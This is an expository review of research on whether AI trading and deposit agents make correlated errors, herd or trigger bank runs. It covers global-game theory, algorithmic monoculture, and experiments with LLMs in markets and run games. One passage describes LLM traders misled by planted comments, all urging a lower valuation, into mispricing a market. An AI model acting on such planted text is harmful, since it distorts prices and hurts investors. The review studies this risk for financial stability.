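In the extreme case, all agents have the same reading and know it. If staying is worthwhile whenever the bank has at least an even chance of surviving, then at any common reading between 0 and 1 the agents could all run or all stay, just as when everyone knows θ. Agents that know they are identical might run on a bank that looks strong or stay with one that looks weak.

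A more accurate model helps when agents share an error without recognising it, because a smaller error does less damage to sound banks. But when agents know they share a reading, greater precision leaves more room for multiple equilibria, so a better model can make the outcome harder to predict.

Many agents would be somewhere between these extremes. An agent might know that half the variance of its error is common but see only the final reading, and so be unable to separate s from u. If its reading is at the cutoff, it has no reason to think the others' readings are higher or lower than its own, because the shared error has moved them all by the same amount and the individual errors are as likely to be positive as negative. If agents know nothing else about θ beforehand, the reasoning that leads to a single threshold still works, and with c/b = 0.5 the cutoff stays at 0.5, which is why the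 example could hold it fixed. Morris, Shin and Muhamet Yildiz later traced the single outcome of global games to beliefs of this kind about how an agent's own position ranks against others'. Correlated errors don't change these beliefs as long as some individual error remains and no agent can separate out the shared part.

Correlation can even weaken the incentive to run. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, show this with two depositors who each receive a bad, middling or good signal about a bank. In the largest run that could be an equilibrium, a depositor stays only if her signal is good. Whether that can happen depends on the depositor with a middling signal, who will run only if she thinks the other is likely enough to have a middling or bad one. The figures below follow the same logic:

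| Signals of the two depositors | Cases in 100, lower correlation | Cases in 100, higher correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 16 | 24 |
| Both middling | 28 | 20 |
| Both good | 16 | 16 |
| One bad, one middling | 12 | 12 |
| One bad, one good | 16 | 0 |
| One middling, one good | 12 | 28 |

In both columns, each depositor has a 30% chance of a bad signal, 40% of a middling one and 30% of a good one. The correlation between their signals rises from 0.27 to 0.67, mainly because the two depositors no longer receive opposite signals. But a depositor with a middling signal now sees a 65% chance that the other's signal is middling or bad, down from 85%. If she needs that chance to be at least 75% before she runs, she runs at the lower correlation but not at the higher one.

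Basak and colleagues propose a different measure of similarity, called concentration along the diagonal. By this measure, information becomes more similar if, whatever signal a player receives, she thinks it more likely that any other player received the same one and less likely that the other received any particular different one. They prove that, in a broad class of coordination games, information is more similar exactly when the set of equilibria in which everyone follows the same rule is larger. The largest possible run then becomes larger and the smallest becomes smaller. A supervisor who expects the worst equilibrium would therefore want depositors to have less similar information, and one who expects the best would want them to have more similar information. The theorem assumes that each additional person who acts changes the others' incentive by the same amount. Games without that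 property, such as a run on a bank with a sharp tipping point, need a stricter definition of similarity.

Sharing a model could also help an agent predict what the others will do. Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019), in *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, studied players who receive noisy private information about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. The players can coordinate on several equilibria when the information about actions is precise, but there is only one when it is poor, as in a standard global game. An agent that knows it shares a model with most other depositors could use its own inclination as a fairly precise guide to theirs. Whether real agents do this is a question for experiments, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium they would reach.

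### Danielsson and Uthemann's three mechanisms

In Danielsson and Uthemann's run model, a fraction µ of investors are AI and the rest are human. The payoffs c and b are the same as in the earlier equations, and each investor sees a private signal and a public one. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI changes the accuracy of private signals, the weight of common information and the speed of exit.

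If AI processes information better, private signals become more precise. This alone does not change which banks fail, because the run threshold stays at c/b, but it makes behaviour more uniform on either side of that threshold. With c/b = 0.5 and normally distributed errors, halving the private error from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the share of depositors who leave a bank with θ = 0.6 from 16% to 2%. At θ = 0.4, it raises the share who leave from 84% to 98%. Sound banks therefore lose fewer deposits by mistake, while weak banks lose more of their deposits, and withdrawals rise more abruptly as θ falls past the threshold.

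The argument about common information rests on how firms obtain AI. Systems share training data and architectures, a few data vendors supply many institutions, and mid-sized firms that can't afford to build their own systems buy from a small number of suppliers. Danielsson and Uthemann represent this as a rise in the precision of public information relative to private information, which can bring back multiple equilibria. They assume this rise rather than derive it. Their first mechanism has the opposite effect, because more precise private signals reduce the relative weight of public ones.

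Which effect is larger depends on how much each kind of signal improves. In the earlier example with α = 16 and β = 100, the ratio α/√β was 1.6, below the limit of 2.51 for a single equilibrium. If AI halves both errors, α rises to 64, β rises to 400 and the ratio doubles to 3.2, so several equilibria become possible. To keep the ratio at 1.6 when the public error halves, private errors would have to fall to a quarter of their original size. Danielsson and Uthemann's conclusion therefore holds under a weaker assumption than theirs, since an equal proportional improvement in both kinds of signal is enough.

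The argument fails if AI mainly improves private information and that information stays private, for example if each agent studies its owner's own dealings with the bank's borrowers. But the information might not stay private for long. Angeletos and Werning showed that trading turns private information into a more precise public price. Also, if a thousand agents use one model to read the same bank's accounts more carefully, they all arrive at nearly the same improved estimate, so much of the gain in precision should count as public.

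To model speed, Danielsson and Uthemann suppose that a human who tries to leave gets out in time with probability p, while an AI agent always does. A failed attempt has the same payoff as staying. The run threshold becomes

θ\* = (c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µ]

The bracket is the largest share of investors that can get out. An investor at the threshold treats every level of exit from zero to that maximum as equally likely, so the bank's chance of survival is θ\* divided by the bracket. Setting that chance equal to c/b gives the formula. With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when all investors are human, 0.40 when half are AI and 0.50 when all are AI. A bank with θ = 0.45 fails only in the third case.

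This result would hold even if the agents shared no model or data feed and had only their speed in common. The threshold never rises above c/b, its value if every human could leave in time. Banks in the model are safer with human customers only because 40% of the people who try to leave fail. If customers can already move their money by phone and p is 0.95, replacing all of them with agents raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.50.

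Danielsson and Uthemann also say that speed gives investors a motive to leave before others do. That is plausible, but their model doesn't include this motive because all the investors in it move at once. They also predict that AI will reduce everyday volatility while making extreme events worse. This doesn't follow from their equations either, which describe a single decision.

### Monoculture when each user is better off

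A separate line of theory concerns whether society loses when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formalizes this question with a model in which two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a more accurate ranking available to both.

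Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm more accurate than two firms' own evaluators that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the runner-up from the same ranking, so the errors that affected the first choice also affect the second. Its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently. The loss doesn't require a crisis or unexpected shock. It can be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates. In some versions of the model, sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps.

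A similar problem arises in the run example. Suppose depositors who judge the bank for themselves have independent errors of 0.1, and a model with an error of 0.08 becomes available. At θ = 0.6, a depositor has an 11% chance of leaving by mistake if she uses the model, compared with 16% if she relies on her own judgement. She should adopt it even if nobody else has, and her reason is stronger if everyone else has, because by using it she will leave exactly when they do. Once all the depositors use the model, the bank fails 11% of the time, whereas before it never failed.

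But incentives differ between hiring and runs, which limits how far the hiring results carry over. Firms compete for candidates, so a firm gains by finding someone its rivals overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, rely partly on this to argue that critics exaggerate the danger. Firms free to choose between common and independent rankings will look for independent information whenever they benefit from it, and the best possible total welfare is at most twice what they achieve. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In a run, a depositor who rightly believes the bank is sound still loses her money if she stays while everyone else leaves. She gains from matching the others, so the market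 pressure that limits monoculture in hiring is weak or reversed.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies freight markets run by LLM agents and finds that the agents agree to an extreme degree on the first day, but that how long they keep agreeing depends on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. Prices, capacities and ratings in that market respond to what the agents do. A crowded carrier can become expensive or run out of space, which gives shippers a reason to go elsewhere, whereas a crowded queue at a bank gives depositors a reason to join it.

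Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm can combine the judgements of many. In their hiring simulations, a common ranking that averaged all the firms' independent estimates did best, followed closely by separate rankings, with an ordinary common ranking further behind. Averaging also makes the bank safer. If one system combines four independent models that each have an error of 0.1, its error is 0.05, and a bank with θ = 0.6 fails 2.3% of the time instead of 16%. Keeping the four models separate, with a quarter of the deposits each, does slightly better, because the bank then fails only if at least three of them are wrong about it, which happens 1.4% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such combined systems are practical, because someone has to pay for every independent source.

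Agents can use different models without using worse ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which studies the limits of learning when errors are correlated, cites earlier work showing that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Two models could therefore be equally accurate about banks overall but give different assessments of a particular bank.

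Hedden and Raghavan find the objection that monoculture hinders learning over time the most persuasive. They simulated people who repeatedly chose whichever of two options looked better and saw only the result of that choice. When everyone shared the same information, a few unlucky early results could make everyone abandon the better option, and nobody then gathered the evidence to correct the mistake. Separate groups found the better option more often. A run is a severe case of this problem, because depositors whose withdrawals close a sound bank may never find out that they were wrong.

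Their objection about independence applies most directly to AI agents. Models in which diversity works well usually assume that separate decision-makers make independent errors, but people share culture, biases and sources of information, and separately built algorithms often share training data. The figures for the bank with θ = 0.6 rest on the same generous assumption, that depositors without agents make independent errors. If human depositors already had a ρ of 0.5, the bank would fail 5% of the time without any agents, and agents with the same σ would make runs on it more likely only if their ρ were above 0.5.

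## Experiments: do AI agents decide alike, and do they follow the crowd?

Several studies have measured how closely LLMs agree, but few tested people on the same task for comparison. Some compare copies of one model, which is like two savers using the same assistant. Others compare models from different companies, which indicates how much variety savers would gain by choosing rival products.

### Copies of one model

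Copies of an LLM don't always give the same answer, because the model picks each word partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested how independent this randomness makes the copies. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on 50 quiz questions in a simulated prediction market. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the price of an answer rose as agents bet on it.

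The errors of any two copies had an average correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favored the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy alone (70.2%), and a market of 40 copies did no better either. Each copy saw the market price before betting, so some of this agreement could come from following earlier bets. But when copies of the same model answered without a market, the correlation was still 0.59, so most of the agreement comes from the model itself.

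Begin and colleagues trace much of this error correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely. They compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this stage. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. The larger version also became more accurate, so developers have good reason to keep preference training even though it makes copies of the model more alike.

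The figure of 1.4 doesn't transfer directly to bank deposits. The quiz covers popular misconceptions, which models may have absorbed from the same texts. The correlation also depends on the model's randomness setting, which the operator controls. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy.

### Models from different companies

Spreading savers across vendors reduces the correlation between their agents' errors but doesn't eliminate it. Begin and colleagues compared small models from four developers and found an average error correlation of 0.40 between different models, against 0.68 between copies of the same model. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

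Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models, from many vendors. One public leaderboard records the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed.

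The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong would also tend to pick the tempting ones. But Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which LLMs' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to judging a bank, because the models had to give a rating instead of a fact. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

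Different brand names don't guarantee different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) reports an experiment from March 2025 in which eight LLMs, from developers in the United States, Canada, France and China, forecast the prices of nine companies' shares and two index funds. Each model received the last price and four economic indicators, such as inflation and unemployment, but no news. Every pair of models had a positive average correlation. The lowest was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral, while GPT and DeepSeek had a median correlation of 1.0. The models agreed most on next-day prices. Claude's one-month forecasts had almost no correlation with the other models'.

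McClellan concludes that such models could all signal "buy" or "sell" at once. Her results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because every prompt contained the last price, and a model with little other information will guess a number close to it. Two models can therefore predict similar prices for tomorrow without agreeing on whether to buy. She also didn't measure accuracy, so her correlations combine shared mistakes with correct forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that research on LLM forecasting has concentrated on accuracy, whereas the risk from many people relying on similar models depends on whether those models' errors coincide.

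### From similar trades to market prices

Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained. Any competent trader should buy an asset worth $120 at a price of $100, so agreement on that trade is weak evidence that models decide alike. The remainder reflects how a model reacts to everything else, such as buying less because the price has been falling. The researchers compared these remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

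The remainders were more alike among more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with Chatbot Arena scores, which come from people's votes between rival answers. They regressed the correlation between two models' remainders on the pair's average capability and on whether both models came from the same company. The regression explained 58% of the variation in correlation when it used MMLU-Pro and 47% when it used Chatbot Arena scores. Capability was a strong predictor in both cases, while sharing a company made no statistically significant difference.

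This result differs from that of Kim and colleagues on the effect of models coming from the same company, but the seven models include only three such pairs, too few to settle the matter. The studies both found that capable models are more alike, and Kim and colleagues' much larger samples make this the firmer finding. It is also more worrying, because savers will usually want the most capable agent they can get.

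The correlations in Ross and colleagues differ somewhat from the shared error in the earlier bank examples. They compare averages of five answers, which removes random variation, so two individual agents would agree less than two averages do. The agreement that remains isn't always a mistake, since buying less when analysts are gloomy may be sensible.

To test how similar decisions affect prices, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each round, LLM agents saw the price and a noisy estimate of the true value, then chose to buy, sell or hold. They traded alongside "noise traders", who placed random orders. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it. The LLM agents in each market were all copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude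 Sonnet 4.6 or a small version of Gemini 2.0). The researchers gradually replaced noise traders with LLM agents.

When the agents had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew, and this was true of all three models. In markets with only LLM traders, the average distance between price and value was 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively whenever the price was wrong. Correlation lowers risk in this setting because all the agents push the price toward the true value.

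In another version, every agent also received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the price is 100 and the displayed value is 120. An agent that takes 25% off the displayed value arrives at 90, so it sells when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of LLM agents, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction was 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, compared with 100% for all three when the comments were neutral.

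This was a severe test because the comments all agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the agents would follow instructions. It had only three runs for each combination of model and market share. Each market used copies of one model, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a mixture of vendors would have limited the damage. A mixture would help only if some of the models discounted the comments.

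Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that three mid-2026 models from different companies each sold their whole position after reading the same false headline. This gives some reason to expect that AI agents would decide alike even if they ran on different companies' models.

Some of the similarity between agents in Ross and colleagues' market arose because they all started with the same amounts of cash and stock, so they reached their limits at about the same time. Using several models would not have changed that. Savers with similar balances and instructions could create the same effect.

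### How an information cascade works

Herding in the strict sense means copying others, so agents that merely react alike to the same news aren't herding. The standard model of herding is the information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own information and copy those who acted before them.

Suppose a bank is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and depositors decide one at a time whether to leave. Each depositor has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. She also sees what earlier depositors did, but not their tips, and she leaves if she thinks the bank is probably unsound. Withdrawals do the bank no harm, so nobody leaves for fear that other people's withdrawals will make it fail, as they would in a run.

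The first depositor gets a bad tip, puts the chance that the bank is unsound at 70%, and leaves. The second depositor can infer from her exit that her tip was bad. If his own tip is also bad, he puts the chance at 84% and leaves too.

The third depositor gets a good tip. It cancels one of the two bad tips she has inferred, but the other still puts the chance that the bank is unsound at 70%, so she leaves despite her own tip. The fourth depositor learns nothing from her exit, because she would have left with either tip. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and leaves whether his tip is good or bad. Everyone after him does the same, so two bad tips may lead a thousand people to leave.

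If a depositor with evenly balanced evidence follows her own tip, then two conflicting tips at the start cancel out and leave the third depositor in the same position as the first. When the bank is sound, any two tips have a 9% chance of both being bad and a 49% chance of both being good. The chance that the crowd eventually makes the wrong choice is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

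In a market, a moving price can stop traders from ignoring their own information and following the crowd. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and two purchases have raised its price from 50 to 84, so the price already reflects two good tips. A trader with a bad tip now values the asset at 70, which is below the price, so she follows her tip and sells. Bank deposits lack this safeguard because a bank pays $100 on a $100 balance however many people have already withdrawn their money, until it runs out of cash.

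### Professionals and LLMs in the same experiment

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published a test of this theory in 2009. They recruited 32 professionals from financial institutions in London and divided them into groups of eight, which traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Tips about its value were right 70% of the time, and everyone saw the earlier trades. Before each trade, participants stated what they would do after a good tip and after a bad one. A computer then chose who would trade and which tip that person received. Asking for both answers shows herding, because someone who would buy either way is ignoring the tip.

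Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with 32 simulated agents in place of the professionals. They ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results across the four models. The agents saw past trades as well as their own earlier choices and reasoning.

The main experiment had two treatments. In one, the price adjusts fully to every trade, so traders always do best by following their own tips. In the other, the market maker who sets the price believes there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. The price therefore moves too little, and after several purchases, buying can be profitable even with a bad tip. The table shows the share of decisions of each type.

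| Planned response to the two tips | Professionals, full price adjustment | LLMs, full price adjustment | Professionals, slow price adjustment | LLMs, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tip in both cases | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one tip, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade either way, with the majority (herding) | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Same trade either way, against the majority (contrarian) | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
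| Same trade either way, no majority | 5% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Don't trade in either case | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against the tip in both cases | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The professionals' figures for herding and contrarian trading are estimates, because the published data don't separate the two exactly. The revised version of Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026) used simulations to divide them.

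The LLMs never herded in either treatment. Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to follow the tip in both treatments, but when prices adjusted slowly, doing so often wasn't the most profitable choice. Herding would have been profitable in 37% of the LLMs' decisions. The professionals herded profitably in only 4% of decisions, though herding would have been profitable in about 40%.

One of Claude 3.7's explanations shows that it ignored earlier trades when valuing the asset. After four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, the price was 62. The model valued the asset at 70 with a good tip and 30 with a bad one. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either tip. The same mistake explains the contrarian trades. Once the price rises above 70, an agent that ignores past trades values the asset below its price whichever tip it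 gets, so it sells while others are buying.

Hansen and Lee caution that an LLM's stated reasoning may not have produced its choice. Llama 3's explanations, for example, mentioned market trends much more often than the other models' did, yet it followed its tip in every decision when the price adjusted slowly.

A third treatment kept the price fixed, which makes it the closest to a bank deposit. Herding would have been profitable in 38% of decisions, but the LLMs followed their own tips in more than 99%. Cipriani and Guarino had run that version with students in 2005, so Hansen and Lee had no data on professionals to compare with the models.

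### Does a profit motive make agents herd?

Hansen and Lee report that their agents herd when researchers guide them towards profit-maximizing decisions, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of guidance. Little changed when the researchers asked the models to act as a professional trader trained to maximize profits or as a robo-advisor programmed to maximize its payoff, or when they promised a million pounds for each unit of the experiment's currency.

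The agents herded often only when the prompt told them that herding was the best choice at that moment. With that prompt and slow price adjustment, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of currency. Herding would have been profitable in 82% of decisions, so they still missed many opportunities. The experiment therefore shows that LLMs can follow advice to herd, but not that a profit motive leads them to discover herding on their own. Hansen and Lee meant the prompt to represent the fine-tuning a financial firm might do, but they acknowledge that a real firm would not know in advance which decisions are best.

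All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Hansen and Lee still used them in a presentation in June 2026. The models' age matters more here than in most experiments because a reasoning mistake kept them from herding. A newer model that learned correctly from other people's trades and tried to maximize profit would herd whenever herding was profitable, so better reasoning could produce more herding than the professionals showed.

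A simulation by Wang and Saxena hints at herding in newer models. They simulated a market with 400 agents based on a model that sold when prices fell, and a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. But a falling price also carries information, so the agents may have been acting on their own judgement.

### Bubbles

People may also follow a crowd in an asset bubble, when buyers pay more than an asset is worth in the hope of reselling it at a still higher price. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) placed LLMs in a laboratory market that is well known for producing bubbles and crashes when people trade, even though the asset has a known fundamental value. They ran some markets with copies of one model and others with several competing models. Large bubbles did not reliably appear. The LLMs also used less varied strategies than people, a comparison that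 few other experiments have made.

Other simulations did produce bubbles. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes a simulation called TwinMarket, in which optimism spread among up to 1,000 agents and became self-fulfilling. The survey also cites laboratory markets in which GPT agents produced bubble-like swings.

The difference is probably due to what the agents knew. Hansen and Lee point out that Henning and colleagues gave their agents full information about dividends and interest rates, so the agents could calculate the asset's value. TwinMarket's agents could pick up each other's opinions through a simulated social network. LLMs may stay close to a value they can calculate but follow one another when they have to rely on opinion. Depositors can rarely calculate how strong their bank is, so TwinMarket is probably the better guide to their situation.

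Economists have standard statistical measures of herding among investors, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied them to live trading by AI agents.

### Moving together without following anyone

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI may make reactions to news more diverse, because agents rely on their own information. Ross and colleagues warn that more capable models act more alike. The two findings are compatible because the experiments distributed information differently. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each agent received its own tip, so agents that followed their tips often acted differently. In Ross and colleagues' market, every agent read the same comments, and agents that share a source of information can move together even if they ignore the crowd.

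The LLMs never herded in the main experiment, but their decisions were more uniform than the professionals'. When prices adjusted slowly, 97% of the LLMs' decisions followed the same rule, compared with 51% of the professionals'. If every participant had received the same bad tip, nearly all the LLM agents would have sold, while the professionals would have reacted in more varied ways.

The cascade example shows how much this can matter. The table describes a sound bank with very many depositors and tips that are right 70% of the time.

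| Where the tips come from | Do depositors watch each other? | Average share that leaves | Chance that nearly everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate tip for each | No | 30% | 0% |
| A separate tip for each | Yes | 16% | 16% |
| One tip for all | No | 30% | 30% |

Herding reduces the average number of mistaken exits, because depositors learn from each other, but it creates a 16% chance of a mass exit. Even without herding, a single shared tip raises that chance to 30%. Mass exits are therefore still a risk when herding rates are low, if most agents read the same data feed.

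Copies of a model can also make the same mistake even when their information is correct. Hansen and Lee reran their experiment with colored tips. The results hardly changed when green meant good news and red meant bad. When they reversed the colors and explained the new meaning, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, although the agents weren't copying each other. Claude 3.7, a newer model from the same company, was unaffected, and Amazon's Nova Pro mostly kept following its tips, so if either had been in the group, the decisions would not all have been wrong. Llama 3 sometimes ignored its tips, and in some of those cases it followed the crowd.

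Neither experiment contains the mutual dependence of a run, in which a depositor has reason to fear other people's withdrawals even if she is sure that the bank's loans are good. In both experiments, the researchers fixed the asset's true value in advance, and selling could not change it. An agent that was sure of the value therefore had no reason to fear others' sales, except for their temporary effect on the price.

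The LLMs neglected the information in other people's past trades. In a bank run, they might also overlook the danger that other people's withdrawals pose and stay in a bank that is about to fail, or they might react strongly once those withdrawals threatened their own payoff. Testing which happens requires a run game, in which each withdrawal makes staying less attractive.

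## Experiments: AI agents playing run games

In a run game, researchers give AI agents a stake in a bank or fund, explain the payment rules and let each agent stay or leave. The results of the two most detailed studies seem to contradict each other. In one, LLM investors never left a strong fund, while in the other, LLM depositors brought down a solvent bank in 77% of trials.

### A fund with 30 active investors

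Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, modeled a fund with 50 investors who own one share each. Thirty of them are active and decide once, all at the same time, whether to redeem. The other 20 never redeem. An investor who redeems gets 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay her, because it can't sell them quickly at full value. If W others redeem, an investor who stays gets

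2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the fund's investments will do. Each redemption takes 1.25 out of the fund but removes only one claim on it, so everyone who stays gets a little less.

| θ | Staying pays if nobody else redeems | Staying pays if all 29 others redeem | Other redemptions at which staying and leaving pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 |
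| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 13.3 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 20.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 24.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 26.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 28.6 |

Regardless of what the others do, an investor should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.764, which the paper gives as 0.77. Between these values, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria if everyone knows θ. Every redemption in this range is wasteful.

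If each investor instead sees θ with a small private error, global-game theory again predicts a single threshold, at which an investor treats every number of other redemptions from 0 to 29 as equally likely. The fraction in the payoff formula equals 1.25 − 12.5/(50 − W), so its average over those 30 cases is

1.25 − 12.5 × (1/21 + 1/22 + … + 1/50)/30 = 1.25 − 12.5 × 0.9015/30 = 0.874

Staying breaks even when 2θ\* × 0.874 = 1, which gives θ\* = 0.572. The threshold rises as the assets become harder to sell. If the fund had to sell only 1.05 of assets for each redemption, θ\* would be 0.51, and if it had to sell 1.35, θ\* would be 0.61.

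Anand and colleagues filled the active places first with Q-learning algorithms and then with LLMs. As a check, they also ran the game with only one active investor. In that version, both kinds of AI correctly switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.5, so any different behavior in the full game comes from the presence of other investors or from default risk.

### Why Q-learners leave a sound fund

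The Q-learners knew nothing about the payoffs at the start. They played 500,000 rounds, choosing mostly at random early on and later choosing whichever action had the higher estimated value. Anand and colleagues repeated this training 25 times. When the fund always paid what it owed, all the learners redeemed below θ = 0.558 and stayed invested above it. An investor who expected each of the others to decide by coin toss would switch at the same point.

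The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund paid anything. At θ = 0.8, an investor who stays along with everyone else gets 2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. Her average payoff is still 1.6, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learners kept redeeming at values of θ up to about 0.85, which is well inside the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

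The cause is how Q-learning updates its estimates. At a learning rate of 0.1, five defaults in a row lower the estimated value of staying from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. At θ = 0.8, the chance of default in all of any given five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough for such streaks to happen. The learner then redeems and no longer observes what staying would have paid. It could correct the mistake only by choosing to stay at random, which becomes rare as training goes on. Its exit also lowers the payoff of the learners that stayed, which lowers their estimates too.

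Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The effect depends heavily on the size of the loss. When the fund paid 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the switching point fell by about 0.2. A lower learning rate only delayed the problem. At θ = 0.8, the learners first discovered that staying was better but later drifted back to redeeming, starting with the fastest learners. When all 50 investors were active and the fund could run out of cash, the switching point rose from about 0.85 to 0.95.

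These algorithms therefore produce mass exits even though fear of other investors plays no part in their decisions, and the result depends on how they train. Constant experimentation would keep their estimates more accurate, though Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because training is costly. But no real fund goes through 500,000 rounds of redemptions, so a firm would have to train such an algorithm in a simulator, which could also calculate what the rejected action would have paid.

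### Why identical LLMs disagree

For the LLM investors, the researchers used DeepSeek's R1 model, because they could read its full reasoning. Each investor was a separate call to the model with the same prompt, which gave the payoff formula and the value of θ. The researchers ran the experiment three times. All 30 investors redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and none did when it was above 0.77. In between, some redeemed, and fewer did so as θ rose.

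This split is surprising because the researchers had set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word every time. Anand and colleagues attribute the disagreement to tiny numerical variations between calls. The prompt gave no basis for guessing what the others would do, and the game has two equilibria, so several lines of reasoning were about equally likely. A tiny variation was enough to change which one the model followed, whereas it would hardly matter if one line were clearly the most likely.

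Another LLM sorted the reasoning of the 30 investors at θ = 0.55. Investors who expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone stayed, and the rest redeemed. Of those who redeemed, some expected the others to play safe, some gave each of the others an even chance of redeeming, and some considered only the worst case. An even chance implies about 14.5 other redemptions, more than the break-even number of 13.3, so redeeming was the best response to that belief. The investors' arithmetic was nearly always correct. In the version with default risk, the break-even numbers in their reasoning matched the true ones at almost every value of θ. Default risk barely changed how many investors redeemed.

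The investors reasoned more alike once each received only a private signal of θ. With signals that could be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, all 30 investors at θ = 0.55 concluded that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff. Sixteen then redeemed and 14 stayed, because their signals differed. In theory, with a cutoff of 0.572, 72% of investors would redeem, or 21 or 22 of the 30. This round had fewer redemptions than that, but the LLMs followed the prediction closely over the whole range of θ.

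| What investors know | Q-learners | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ, and the fund always pays | All redeem below 0.558, none above | All redeem below 0.5, none above 0.77, some in between |
| θ, and the fund may default | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| A private signal within 0.01 of θ | Close to theory, with a switch near 0.57 | Close to theory, with a switch near 0.57 |
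| A private signal within 0.05 of θ | Redeem more than theory predicts | Close to theory overall; 16 of 30 redeem at θ = 0.55 |

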